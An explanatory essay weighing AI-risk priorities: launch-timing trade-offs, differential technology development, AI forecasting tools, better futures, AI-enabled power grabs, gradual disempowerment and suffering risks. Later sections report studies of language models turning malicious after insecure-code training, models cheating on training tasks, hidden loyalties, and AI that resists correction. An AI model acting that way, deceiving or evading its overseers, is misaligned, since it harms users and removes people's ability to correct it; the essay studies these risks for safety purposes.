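Background danger is a state risk, which grows with the time spent exposed to it. The danger of launching advanced AI is largely a step risk, which comes from the transition itself. A society that spends 40 years with a 0.5% yearly chance of catastrophe faces a total risk of about 18%, and shortening that period to 20 years cuts the total to under 10%. But if ten dangerous advances each carry a 2% risk, the total is about 18% whether they take 20 years or 40. Moving faster can even raise the total if it leaves researchers less time to prepare for each advance. For example, if the risk of each rose from 2% to 2.5%, the total would be about 22%.

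Aschenbrenner's model, in which richer societies spend more on safety, gives another reason to reach advanced AI sooner. Faster growth can increase danger in the short run and still improve the chance of long-term survival, because society becomes rich enough to protect itself sooner. Thorstad's doubts about how well safety spending works apply here too. The model also concerns growth in general, but AI that makes everyone richer could create new dangers faster than the extra money removes old ones.

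In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), Charles Jones considers how much danger growth itself could justify. As Bostrom describes it, a planner who wants to maximize total welfare decides how long to run an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. The best duration depends heavily on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks as people consume more.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose AI raises consumption by 10% a year with a 1% yearly risk of extinction, and a planner compares plans by multiplying the chance of survival by the welfare of a typical year afterwards. Running the AI longer is worthwhile as long as people value a year of life at less than ten times a year's consumption, since 10% divided by 1% is ten. If this ratio starts at five, then with logarithmic utility it takes 50 years of growth to reach ten, by which time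 the total risk of extinction is 39%. If the value of extra consumption instead falls with the square of what people already have, the ratio reaches ten after six years, at a total risk of 6%.

Jones finds that the planner should tolerate much more risk if AI also lowers death rates. Extra consumption matters less as people grow richer, but extra years of life remain valuable and can be compared directly with the years a catastrophe would take away. On Bostrom's simple formula, doubling life expectancy from 40 to 80 years justifies a risk of catastrophe of up to 50%, even for people who are already rich. This holds only for people alive now, because extinction would also prevent every later life.

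Even slight concern for those later lives, far short of the astronomical weight Bostrom once gave them, greatly changes his results. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, the best time to launch under his timing formula is after 9.4 years, at a risk of 18.6%, which gives a life expectancy of about 910 years. If people would give up a tenth of that expectancy for the sake of future generations, they could wait almost 20 years, and the risk at launch would be about 6%.

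Häggström accuses Bostrom of choosing a narrow moral view that favours haste, the person-affecting view, while keeping the option of disowning its conclusions. Bostrom had already said that he does not endorse it as the whole truth. He thinks it may be one part of a better view, and that working out what each part implies is useful when ethics is complicated. This is a normal way to do philosophy, but it makes the result one consideration among several, and a policymaker who took it as a finished answer would be misreading the paper.

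### Consent and unequal stakes

Häggström argues that informed consent is essential because people could not opt out of the launch of an AI that might kill everybody, as a patient can refuse surgery. He concedes that requiring every person on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but asks for at least a solid majority of the world's population.

When another reader complained that the surgery comparison ignored what the patient wanted, Bostrom replied that patients make the final decision, and that an analysis of the trade-offs can help them make it. He argued that the same analysis is useful no matter who should decide about AI. This answers the charge that studying the question is illegitimate, but it doesn't address Häggström's point about action, because a company could launch a system based on such calculations without consulting anyone.

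Consent would be hard to get because people's interests differ. Bostrom argues that the old and the sick should want superintelligence sooner than the young and healthy do, because they may not live to see a later launch. The poor and miserable should also want it sooner than people who are comfortable, because they have less to lose. He concludes that if society gives extra weight to those who are worst off, it should generally move faster. He admits that grandparents may want a slower pace for their grandchildren's sake, but expects younger people's concern for their parents and grandparents to roughly balance this.

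His argument from fairness depends on the benefits reaching the people who most need them. In every version of his formula, everyone who survives gets the longer life, but an expensive treatment might go to the rich first. If only half the population received it and the rest kept their 40 years, the threshold for launching would fall only slightly, from 97.1% to 94.4%, but the people who went without the treatment would risk death and gain nothing.

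### Society's speed and one person's work

Someone who accepts these arguments still need not take a job building more capable models. Bostrom writes that "nobody has full control over AGI timelines", which he thinks depend largely on technical difficulty and competitive investment. He also thinks small changes in the length of the final pause probably matter more than equally small changes in when AGI arrives.

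One person's effect could still be valuable, because about 7,000 people die every hour and a worker who brought a safe superintelligence forward by an hour might save thousands of lives. But doing so may also leave an hour less for safety research. If the risk is 20% and a year of research would cut it by a tenth, losing an hour of research means about 18,000 more deaths in expectation, which is more than the hour saves. If the risk is 5%, the expected loss is about 4,600 lives, and going faster is better. A worker who is unsure which risk estimate is closer to the truth does not know whether the job does good or harm, and doubling the effort would not help.

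Faster safety research, by contrast, makes an earlier launch worthwhile. In the case with a 50% starting risk, if researchers could cut the risk by half each year instead of by a tenth, the best launch date would move from 9.4 years away to 3.9, the risk at launch would drop from 18.6% to 3.4%, and life expectancy would rise from about 910 years to about 1,230. Someone who mainly wants people alive today to see a cure for ageing may therefore do more for them by working on safety than by speeding up AI.

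## The case for beneficial and protective technology

*Differential technology development* means changing the order in which technologies arrive, so that protective ones come before dangerous ones. People who disagree about how fast AI should advance can still agree about which technologies should come first. For example, a vaccine does more good before an epidemic than after it, however fast medicine advances overall.

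### Changing the order of inventions

In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom proposed that governments and funders slow dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. In biology, that meant promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors while delaying biological weapons. He doubted that bans would work, because somebody will probably develop any technology with large commercial potential, and a single breach of a ban on a self-copying weapon could be fatal. Governments and funders have more power over how quickly a technology develops than over whether it is developed at all, so they can influence the order in which technologies arrive.

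Bostrom later used the term "technological completion conjecture" for the idea that people will eventually obtain every important capability that technology can provide, unless research effectively stops. Some scientists conclude that steering research is futile. *Differential technological development*, an introduction to the subject on an effective altruism forum, quotes Bostrom's reply that it also matters when a technology arrives, who develops it and in what circumstances. He added that scientists who call funding cuts futile because other countries would do the work anyway almost never say the same about funding increases.

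Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues developed the strategy in a preprint for researchers and policymakers. They distinguish four kinds of technology:

- *Risk-increasing technologies* create a danger or enlarge one. An example is a method for making a virus spread more easily between people.
- *Safety technologies* make a risky technology less dangerous in itself. Three de Havilland Comets, the first commercial jet airliners, crashed in their first year, and other manufacturers quickly learned to build much safer jets.
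- *Defensive technologies* protect people from a danger without changing its source. A vaccine doesn't stop anyone from releasing a virus, but fewer people fall ill.
- *Substitute technologies* provide the same benefit with less risk. Refrigerators once used ammonia, which is poisonous, until manufacturers switched to the much less toxic chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs).

*Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024) uses jets and refrigerators to explain when markets supply safety. Passengers avoid airlines whose planes crash, so manufacturers have a strong reason to fix the problem. Markets do much worse when the harm falls on third parties, takes decades to appear or is hard to measure. CFCs made kitchens safer but damaged the ozone layer, and refrigerator buyers had no reason to pay to prevent that.

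### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed a more optimistic version of the strategy in his essay *My Techno-Optimism* (2023). His version, *defensive acceleration* or d/acc, means continuing to develop technology quickly while favouring tools that make defence easier than attack. These tools would protect people from physical attack, disease, hacking and false information. He also prefers tools that no single authority controls, because a government that used mass surveillance to keep people safe could itself become a threat.

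The market already pays for some protective technology, such as secure software for companies. For the rest, Nielsen suggests a venture capital fund, which taxes on activities that impose risks on other people could help finance.

One of Buterin's examples of defence against false information is Community Notes, a system run by the social network X. Volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts. X displays a note publicly only if people who have usually disagreed with one another rate it as helpful. X now also lets outside developers submit notes written by AI, which made a field test possible.

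For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI note writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. It searched the web and X for evidence and wrote a note when it judged there was enough to justify one. It published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. Li and Bakker compared these with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 people. They scored each rating as 1 for helpful, 0.5 for somewhat helpful and 0 for not helpful.

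Among politically neutral raters, human notes scored about 0.79, and AI notes scored about 0.10 higher. The advantage was almost as large among left-leaning raters, but only about 0.01 among right-leaning ones. The AI writer did especially well on health claims and conspiracy theories. It had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content, where people may soon need the most help.

Fewer of the AI notes met X's standard for public display (13%, compared with 18% of the human notes). The AI writer could respond only after enough users had flagged a post, so its notes usually came later and collected fewer ratings, which lowers a note's score. To correct for this, Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes then scored 0.21 on average and the human notes 0.18, but the difference in how many qualified for display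 was not statistically significant.

The test shows that AI can write notes that volunteers like at least as much as those written by people. It did not measure whether readers ended up with more accurate beliefs, which is the benefit that matters for defence.

### AI tools for reducing risk

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to superintelligent AI, has applied the strategy to AI itself. Its *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) proposes speeding up AI tools that would help people understand what is coming, help them reach agreements, or reduce particular dangers. People can speed up their development by collecting training data, designing tests of performance, persuading companies to set aside computing power, or making the tools easier to use and trust. For example, someone who wants AI to help leaders avoid bad decisions could start by compiling a dataset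 of past mistakes.

Forecasting is the most advanced of these applications. In September 2026, AI systems took first, second and fifth place among hundreds of entrants in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting competition run by Metaculus, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Seven months earlier, Metaculus (2026) had announced annual prizes of $175,000 for AI forecasters and projected that its professional forecasters would stay ahead of AI until mid-2027.

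Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares AI with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. If the leading AI system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap as large as the one observed would appear by chance about 41% of the time, so the data give no good reason to think that either is better. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts come from a single exercise in 2024, while the AI systems have kept improving. Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells human forecasts, but the objection is fair. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, also calls AI's tournament wins "more like exhibition results" than strict head-to-head contests.

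Customers are already paying for AI forecasting systems. Hedge funds have been the quickest to buy, and the startup Mantic has worked for a large American company and the British government, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*. But policymakers often need conditional forecasts, such as how a six-month pause in AI training would change the risk of catastrophe. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a blog post from November 2026, reports that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions in tests about a year earlier. Experts thought it was still behind the best human forecasters.

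Tools for reaching agreements are at an earlier stage. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*, published in April 2026, describes a system that would interview up to 300 people, work out where they agree and propose a decision they could all accept. A research system called the Habermas Machine did something similar in 2024. In another design, each side's AI representative would negotiate through a neutral mediator that could receive secrets without passing them on. A third design would let rivals check, without revealing sensitive information, that everyone was keeping a deal. Two AI companies might use it to verify a joint pause in training. High-stakes negotiations, however, would need better security than is now possible.

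Charities pay for some of the early work. The Future of Life Foundation's *Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning* offered people $25,000 to $50,000 each to spend 12 weeks in 2025 developing tools for coordination and better understanding. Several projects have continued, some with the foundation's support, according to a comment in Forethought's newsletter.

Tools aimed at particular dangers include automated safety research, AI that improves computer security and systems that detect new pathogens. AI companies have their own reasons to pay for security. An early example is Anthropic's use of Claude to help replace outside software with its own. Pathogen detection depends more on governments and charities, because most of the people it protects are not its customers.

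Forethought recommends that perhaps 30% of people working on existential risk should already be focusing on these kinds of AI tools, and expects that more than half may eventually do so. It bases these shares on judgment rather than calculation. Whether the shares are sensible depends largely on how much sooner the extra workers could make useful tools available.

### How to count the benefit

A purely beneficial application mainly changes when its benefits arrive and has little effect on the probability of catastrophe. If the application would have been developed anyway, a worker's contribution is the number of years gained multiplied by the yearly benefit.

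Suppose a tool provides a benefit *B* each year. A team releases it at time *t*<sub>team</sub>. Without the team, a company would have released it at *t*<sub>market</sub>, or later AI would have made it easy to build at *t*<sub>AI</sub>, whichever came first. If the team is ahead of both, its contribution is:

$$B\times\bigl(\min(t_{\text{market}},\,t_{\text{AI}})-t_{\text{team}}\bigr)$$

The table uses invented numbers for a medical tool that would save 1,000 lives a year and that a team of 20 could release in one year.

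| What would happen without the team | Time gained | Lives saved by the team | Average per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody would build it for 11 years | 10 years | 10,000 | 500 |
| Later AI would build it in 4 years | 3 years | 3,000 | 150 |
| A company would sell it in 18 months | 6 months | 500 | 25 |
| A company would sell it in 1 year | None | 0 | 0 |

The tool is equally useful in every row. The average overstates what the twentieth worker adds if the other 19 would have finished almost as soon anyway.

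Commercial demand reduces the gain from working on some beneficial technologies, such as forecasting. According to Astral Codex Ten, general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind specialised forecasting systems. A startup that builds the best forecaster therefore gives its customers roughly a six-month lead. Someone who joins one of several competing startups adds less, because its customers could use a competitor instead.

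Forethought expects market forces to limit the time gained to weeks or months for the most commercially attractive tools, while others might arrive many months or even years sooner. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) also warns that charitable work may displace commercial work, so that progress returns to its old path when the funding stops. The best opportunities are therefore likely to be tools that many people need but few will pay for, so systems for verifying treaties are more promising than stock-market forecasts if governments would use them.

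Later AI shrinks the gain in a different way, because it may soon do in an afternoon what now takes a team two years. Forethought suggests choosing work that will be slower to automate, such as experiments that run on biological timescales. If a trial must follow patients for three years, starting it today may keep most of the time gained, even if AI could design the same trial in seconds next year. Good datasets may also stay useful longer than software written for one model, which can become obsolete when the next one arrives.

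People who care most about the distant future have another reason to put less weight on bringing benefits forward. The researcher Paul Christiano, quoted in *Differential technological development*, imagines replacing the world of 1800 with that of 1900. People would have had a much better century, but in the long run the same things would have happened 100 years sooner. He expects progress to reach natural limits eventually, so distant generations would gain little from an earlier start. A cure is still just as valuable to the people it saves, but the argument gives those who take the impersonal view a reason to prefer technology that changes what the long-run future is like.

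The value of developing a protective technology sooner depends on how much it shortens the period when an attack is possible but the defence isn't ready. Suppose that a new means of attack will arrive in month 12 and the defence against it in month 16, and that each month in between carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disaster that kills everyone. Bringing the defence forward by one month would save 800,000 of today's eight billion people in expectation. Bringing it forward by four months would save four times as many. Bringing it forward by eight months would save no more than that, because the attack isn't possible before month 12.

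Given these numbers, even a short gain might be important when AI is advancing quickly. But the result depends heavily on a probability that nobody has measured. If the monthly chance of disaster were one in a billion, a month gained would save only eight lives in expectation, and the medical tool in the table would usually be the better choice.

### Deciding which technologies protect

Nielsen doubts that people can reliably tell which technologies will reduce risk. He gives five examples on which well-informed people disagree:

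- The ability to strike back after a nuclear attack could devastate another country, but its purpose is to deter anyone from attacking.
- A missile shield looks defensive, but a country that felt safe behind one might be more willing to strike first.
- Brain-computer interfaces might help people keep up with AI, or help companies and governments control them.
- Vaccines protect people, but an army could vaccinate its own side before releasing a disease.
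- Geoengineering, which means deliberately altering the climate, might limit global warming but could disrupt the Indian monsoon and threaten food supplies.

Bostrom's original proposal is an even better example. In 2002 he listed superintelligence among the technologies most worth promoting, because it could reduce other risks, such as those from nanotechnology. He acknowledged its dangers but thought humanity would have to face them eventually. Nielsen replies that superintelligence would make matters worse if it helped attackers more than defenders. He suspects that few people today would call it protective, and wonders whether opinions have changed because people now worry more about AI than about nanotechnology. A funder who followed Bostrom's 2002 advice could have spent years speeding up the technology that many people now consider the greatest danger.

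Even so, Nielsen does not reject the strategy. He thinks it is often reasonably clear whether an existing technology reduces risk, as with fire-resistant building materials, and that the difficulty is in predicting the distant future. He recommends that independent people with different views regularly reassess each line of work, and that researchers study which past technologies had surprising effects. Forethought similarly favours projects that pay off soon, because the near future is easier to predict. This advice is sensible, but tools against already obvious dangers are more likely to have paying customers, so an extra worker will often gain less time by building them.

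### Misuse and the pace of dangerous work

A tool that protects people can also help attackers. Software that finds security flaws can help engineers repair them, but it can also help criminals break in. Forethought acknowledges that confidential negotiation tools could help companies fix prices or a small group plan a coup. Tools for making binding commitments could encourage extortion by making threats more credible.

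Forethought answers that better coordination would bring very large benefits and help the rest of society resist such groups. It therefore supports carefully chosen designs and is wary of speeding up coordination tools in general, but admits it does not yet know which designs are best. Until someone can show how a particular design favours honest users, a worker should treat its effect on the risk of dystopia as uncertain.

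Speeding up defence achieves little if the danger speeds up equally. Bostrom's strategy included slowing dangerous technologies, but Forethought concentrates on accelerating protective ones, mainly because a small group can build a useful tool without anyone's permission. Slowing a technology usually requires wide agreement, because other developers can take over work that one group abandons. It also creates opponents, while most people welcome a beneficial tool.

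Nielsen is more hopeful about restraint. He compares bans to the locks on his house, which would not stop a determined burglar but are still worth having. He thinks public opposition may have stopped or greatly delayed some kinds of nuclear technology by raising their cost, without a direct ban. Delaying a danger by a few months protects people as well as having the defence ready a few months sooner, so there is no reason in principle to pursue only one.

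Some protective tools could also speed up AI as a whole. Forethought expects negotiation software to have very little effect on the pace of AI, because it might attract investment but would also draw talented people away from core research. Automating safety research is riskier, since the same methods might help automate capabilities research. If such a project brings a defence forward by four months and the danger forward by one, the period without protection shrinks by three months, but people have one month less to prepare in other ways.

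## The case for preventing dystopia and improving the future that survives

Protective technology can keep people alive without making their future a good one. In *Introducing Better Futures* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that people who care about the long-term future focus too much on survival and too little on how good life will be if humanity survives. He thinks the two deserve roughly equal priority.

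### Survival multiplied by flourishing

Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), a supplement to MacAskill's essay, treats the expected value of the future as a product:

$$V = S\times F$$

*S* is the chance that humanity gets through this century without extinction or another disaster that leaves the future almost worthless. *F*, for flourishing, is the average value of the future if humanity does, as a share of the best future people could feasibly achieve.

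Suppose *S* is 80% and *F* is 10%, which are close to MacAskill's own estimates. On average, the future is then worth 8% as much as the best one. Making survival certain would raise that value to 10%, a gain of 2 points. Raising flourishing to 100%, with survival still at 80%, would bring the value to 80%, a gain of 72 points, or 36 times as much. Raising flourishing from 10% to just 12.5% would do as much good as making survival certain.

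The ratio between the two gains is *S*(1 − *F*) / *F*(1 − *S*), and it changes greatly with the estimates:

| Chance of survival | Flourishing | Gain from certain survival | Gain from full flourishing | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 50% | 17.5 points | 32.5 points | 1.9 |
| 80% | 10% | 2 points | 72 points | 36 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.25 points | 90.25 points | 361 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.01 points | 98.01 points | 9,801 |

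The argument depends on flourishing being much further from its maximum than survival is. MacAskill thinks a society like today's, without its worst flaws and with plenty of everything people want, might still fall far short of what is possible. Someone who thinks such a society would have most of what matters might put *F* at 80% too, which would make the ratio 1. Forecasting can't settle this disagreement, because it is partly about what makes a future valuable.

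### From the size of a problem to its priority

The ratio of 36 compares two complete solutions, and nobody can deliver either. To compare two real projects, let *s* be the share of the risk to survival that one project removes, and *f* the share of the missing flourishing that the other supplies for the same effort. An improvement may also fade, so let *d* be the fraction of the future over which it lasts, counting every period equally. Flourishing work then does more good if:

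$$\frac{S(1-F)}{F(1-S)}\times\frac{f}{s}\times d > 1$$

In the career estimate, the student assumed that doubling safety research would remove 5% of the risk. With a ratio of 36, the same effort spent on flourishing would do as much good if it permanently supplied about 0.14% of what is missing. If the improvement lasted for only the first hundredth of the future, it would have to supply 14%.

Few laws or institutions have lasted even a thousand years, so *d* could be tiny. It would be larger if people soon made decisions that are hard to reverse, such as which values to give superintelligent AI or who owns the resources of other solar systems. MacAskill argues that lasting improvements are possible, and his case depends on this claim at least as much as on the ratio.

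*The Basic Case for Better Futures* estimates that flourishing is 10 to 100 times more neglected than survival, and 10 to 100 times harder to make progress on. If these differences cancelled out, flourishing work would keep its 36-fold advantage. Combining the extremes of the two ranges puts the advantage anywhere from 3.6-fold to 360-fold. On the least favourable ratio in the table, 1.9, flourishing work could be worth only a fifth as much as survival work. *The case for trying to make good futures better* claims that flourishing work is the better choice at the margin. MacAskill says only that the two are in the same range, which is more reasonable because the inputs are guesses.

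The same facts can make a problem both neglected and hard to solve. The American government values preventing one death at about $10 million, so avoiding a 0.1-percentage-point chance of a disaster that would kill all Americans would be worth more than $1 trillion to Americans. As the danger becomes clearer, they will probably spend more on avoiding it. There is no similar demand for sharing out distant solar systems wisely, and people may actively oppose some improvements, such as rights for AI systems that turn out to be conscious. Many improvements also need international rules, whereas a company can pay for alignment research on its own.

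Forethought replies that work on AI takeover seemed just as hopeless a decade ago. Researchers made progress by studying small versions of that problem, and they could do the same here by working out what values current models should have or who should own asteroids. But building a field takes years, so this work looks better if artificial general intelligence is at least three years away.

MacAskill's series is mostly about making good futures better. Preventing dystopia is a more urgent part of the same problem, and researchers have described several ways one could arise.

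### Seizing power with AI

Anyone who wants to rule by force has always needed other people's help. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) points out that soldiers and police can refuse orders, or stand aside while others overthrow the government. A ruler whose army, police and civil service consisted of obedient AI would face neither risk. AI could also detect protests early enough to stop them, and replace the workers whose strikes might otherwise halt the economy.

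This danger could arise even if AI works as intended. *Extreme power concentration*, a forum post surveying the problem, supposes that researchers solve alignment and AI reliably does what its operators want. The operators would then have immense power and could create states more stable and totalitarian than any in history.

A group with a vast AI workforce might not need a coup to take power. Rose Hadshar, a Forethought researcher whom Qureshi quotes, points out that checks and balances developed over centuries to work at human speed. The group might get around them before courts or legislatures could respond. Elections could continue without deciding anything important.

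Many concentrations of power are harmful without being permanent. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* uses "extreme" only for a severe and lasting loss of power by most people in the world. There are plausible ways AI could cause such a loss, but no past example from which to estimate its probability. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, a guide for people choosing careers, ranks the problem among the world's most pressing but describes its scope and possible solutions as highly uncertain.

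### Losing influence gradually

Kulveit and colleagues are more concerned about a future in which nobody seizes power. They argue that economies and governments serve people reasonably well partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to workers, and consumer spending accounts for about 70% of the economy.

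If AI does most jobs better and more cheaply, companies that keep people in charge will lose business to companies that don't. Workers will have less income to spend, so businesses will have less reason to make what workers want. People may also stop learning skills they expect AI to replace, which makes replacement more likely. Governments could become like states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on taxing their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them.

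Laws could protect people's income or their role in decisions, but companies that profit from AI could use their money to influence politicians and public opinion. That could lead to weaker laws and still larger profits. Kulveit and colleagues therefore doubt that politics would reliably correct the economy, or that culture would correct politics.

The result could be comfortable. In what they call *relative disempowerment*, people grow richer but control a shrinking share of the economy. They compare this to many Indigenous cultures in North America, which have better tools for making and sharing art than ever but little influence over the countries around them. In *absolute disempowerment*, people can no longer afford necessities because AI systems outbid them for land and energy.

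*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) considers people's loss of influence over society's direction permanent when they have no realistic way to regain it. Letting AI make a decision is not a permanent loss if people can later change the rules or take the decision back. A permanent loss of influence would be a catastrophe even if everyone were alive and prosperous.

Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that such scenarios include feedback that makes matters worse but omit feedback that would slow or reverse the decline. People who expect to lose their jobs or their say in politics will organise, and governments may respond long before AI can replace everyone. He therefore considers a smooth slide into such a scenario unlikely. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance but expect competition and corporate influence to overcome it.

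Jedlička is right that the slide is not inevitable. But strikes and votes work best while companies and governments still need people, so when people resist matters as much as how strongly they do. The conflict he expects could itself be dangerous, particularly if one side used AI to end it.

Resistance would be harder to organise if people did not notice what they were losing. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that human control could decline too subtly to detect in time. It calls for a formal definition of gradual disempowerment, because without one researchers cannot measure it. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for an early form of disempowerment in people's use of language models. It counts people as disempowered when relying on AI distorts their view of reality or leads them to make value judgments that are not really their own. This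 is evidence about individuals, and the paper treats the loss of influence over whole institutions as a more permanent and pervasive problem.

### Futures with vast suffering

The worst dystopias would contain more suffering than all of history. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes how this could happen without anyone intending it. If some AI systems can suffer, companies might run trillions of them in terrible conditions because that is the cheapest way to get work done. Scientists simulating evolution might create millions of suffering creatures without realising it. Both examples depend on computer programs being able to suffer, which nobody knows how to test.

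Other futures involve deliberate cruelty. Taylor's *Measurement Research Agenda* focuses mainly on advanced AI systems that create suffering during conflicts with each other. One system might threaten to torture the beings another cares about, and do so if negotiations failed. A system that could bind itself to its threats would be especially dangerous because it could not back down.

The Center on Long-Term Risk, a British charity that works on such risks, hopes to change how AI systems bargain. Its researchers are studying *safe Pareto improvements*, changes to how both sides negotiate that leave each better off whatever strategy it started with. For example, two people about to fight over a prize might agree to give it to whoever would have won, which avoids the injuries without either side giving up bargaining power. One side may still refuse, perhaps because it fears that its opponent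 will demand more once there is no risk of injury.

The Center on Long-Term Risk also studies how AI systems become malicious. Its *Research* page summarises experiments in which Betley, Warncke and colleagues trained language models to write insecure code without warning the user. Some of the models then gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects and claimed that AI should enslave humans. Up to half of the answers were misaligned. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class. The experiments show that training can produce malicious behaviour that nobody asked for. They are only weak evidence about future conflicts, because a model that writes cruel sentences may lack both the ability and the tendency to carry out a lasting campaign of cruelty.

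Few people work on these problems, so an extra worker could be unusually valuable. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a charity, was seeking only $400,000 to meet its 2026 budget. Its *Annual Review and Fundraiser 2025* warns that interventions that seem sensible could make bad futures more likely, so an extra worker could also do harm.

### When lowering one risk raises another

Making AI perfectly obedient makes it less likely to seize power for itself but more useful to a person who wants to seize power. Suppose this work lowers the chance of extinction by five percentage points, raising the chance of an ordinary future by two points and the chance of a permanent dictatorship by three. On the scale used earlier, extinction is worth 0 and an ordinary future 50. If life under the dictatorship is poor but still worth living, and the dictatorship is worth 10, the work is worth 1.3, about half of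 the 2.5 it would be worth if all five points went to ordinary futures. If the dictatorship is worth −50, the work is worth −0.5. With these invented numbers, the work does harm only if the dictatorship is worth less than about −33.

One solution is to build AI that refuses to help anyone seize power. MacAskill favours AI that has good values of its own and also accepts human correction. But an AI that can refuse an order because it judges the order wrong may also resist correction when it is mistaken. Its designers would have to decide which orders it may refuse, and people disagree about that too.

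Preventing extinction can also preserve a badly run world. *The Basic Case for Better Futures* describes two equally likely situations. In a well-run world, flourishing is 19% and the risk of catastrophe is 2%. In a badly run one, flourishing is 1% and the risk is 38%. The averages are 10% and 20%, as in MacAskill's example. But if someone prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, there is a 95% chance (38 / 40) that the world was the badly run one. Average flourishing in the future they save is therefore only 1.9%, about a fifth of the 10% that the simple model implies.

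This correction depends on danger and bad government occurring together. Forethought gives a possible exception. If computers can produce much more intelligence than people expect, AI is more dangerous, but its best use could also create more value. The worlds that most need saving could then have unusually good prospects if they survive.

A reader of *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, a forum post about MacAskill's argument, asked whether the argument assumes that every kind of survival is better than extinction. It assumes only that survival is better on average. Suppose extinction is worth 0. If nine out of ten possible futures are worth 20 and the other is worth −50, the average is 13 and survival is worth protecting. If the bad one is worth −200, the average is −2, and raising the chance of survival does harm unless someone also improves the future. People who give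 great weight to suffering are more likely to reach that conclusion.

Defenders of safety work reply that much of it lowers several of these risks at once. A comment on *AI-enabled coups* argues that someone who used AI to seize power would have to trust it, because they could not easily use people to control it. A misaligned AI would then have an excellent opportunity to take power, so preventing such coups would also make AI takeover less likely. Similarly, tests that reveal hidden goals can expose both an AI secretly loyal to its company's chief executive and one that became hostile by accident.

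The Center on Long-Term Risk, for example, became interested in malicious models because of the danger of vast suffering. Its researchers helped develop *inoculation prompting*, which adds an instruction during training that openly asks for the unwanted behaviour. The instruction makes the behaviour less surprising, so training changes the model's general character less, and the model behaves better once the instruction is removed. Anthropic has found that the method also reduces misalignment in models that learn to cheat on their training tasks.

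The reply is weakest for gradual disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues argue that aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions won't be enough to prevent it, because every company could have a perfectly obedient system and still replace its workers to keep up with competitors. They write that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping it. Someone who thinks gradual disempowerment is the most likely route to dystopia therefore has more reason to work on measuring human influence, or on laws and institutions that protect it, than to join an alignment team.

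## The case for working on something other than AI

The value of AI safety work depends on forecasts about AI. A mosquito net, by contrast, lowers a child's chance of dying of malaria this year whether advanced AI arrives in 2028, in 2080 or never. Global health programmes also produce measurable results, so donors can find and correct their mistakes. Work on animal welfare and pandemics shares some of these advantages.

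### What it costs to save a life

GiveWell, an American organisation, researches charities and directs donations to those it considers most effective. The table shows GiveWell's (2021) cost estimates for its main programmes, updated in November 2025 and covering grants from 2022 to 2024.

| Programme | Cost of delivery | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|
| Vitamin A supplements | $2 per child | $3,500 |
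| Malaria medicine | $7 per child | $4,000 |
| Cash incentives for vaccination | $146 per additional infant vaccinated | $4,500 |
| Mosquito nets | $6 per net | $5,500 |

Saving a life costs far more than a bed net because most children who receive one would have survived without it. Some charities ignore this. GiveWell (2017) quotes the philosopher Peter Singer describing a charity that told donors a $10 net could save a life.

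GiveWell's totals for 2025 provide a rough check on the table. *Help Us Respond to Enormous Global Needs*, a collection of GiveWell's recent posts, reports that GiveWell directed $427 million to programmes it expects to save 86,000 lives. That is about $5,000 per life, although both figures come from GiveWell's own models.

Those models are often wrong. GiveWell (2023) calls its estimates "extremely rough", and after new research it raised its rating of one cash-transfer programme three- to fourfold. In 2011 it found errors in a published estimate it had been relying on, which was off by a factor of about 100. GiveWell's *Looking Back to Give Better* (2026) found that one of its past grants had done about twice as much good as expected. GiveWell also searches for errors in its own work, and its *What We Learned From Red Teaming Our Top Charities* warns that it may have overrated vitamin A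 by about 20% by ignoring its overlap with an antibiotic programme.

Researchers could make these corrections because they could count deaths, treatments and costs. Most of the errors were also small compared with the disagreement about AI safety, where the two career estimates discussed earlier differ by a factor of about 2,700.

### A comparison that counts only people alive now

At $5,000 per life, $100 million spent on global health saves 20,000 lives. Suppose the same sum could instead reduce the chance of an AI catastrophe that would kill all eight billion people alive. The two uses save the same number of lives in expectation if the reduction is:

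$$\Delta p=\frac{100{,}000{,}000/5{,}000}{8{,}000{,}000{,}000}=0.0000025$$

This is 2.5 in a million. The calculation doesn't count future generations, so Thorstad's objections to estimates of how many people will ever live don't apply to it.

Changing the health figures moves the threshold only a little, to 3.6 in a million at $3,500 per life saved or 2.3 in a million at $5,500. GiveWell's programmes mostly save young children, who have more years ahead of them than the average person. If each child gains 60 years and the average person would lose 40 in a catastrophe, safety work must reduce the risk by 3.75 in a million to save as many years of life.

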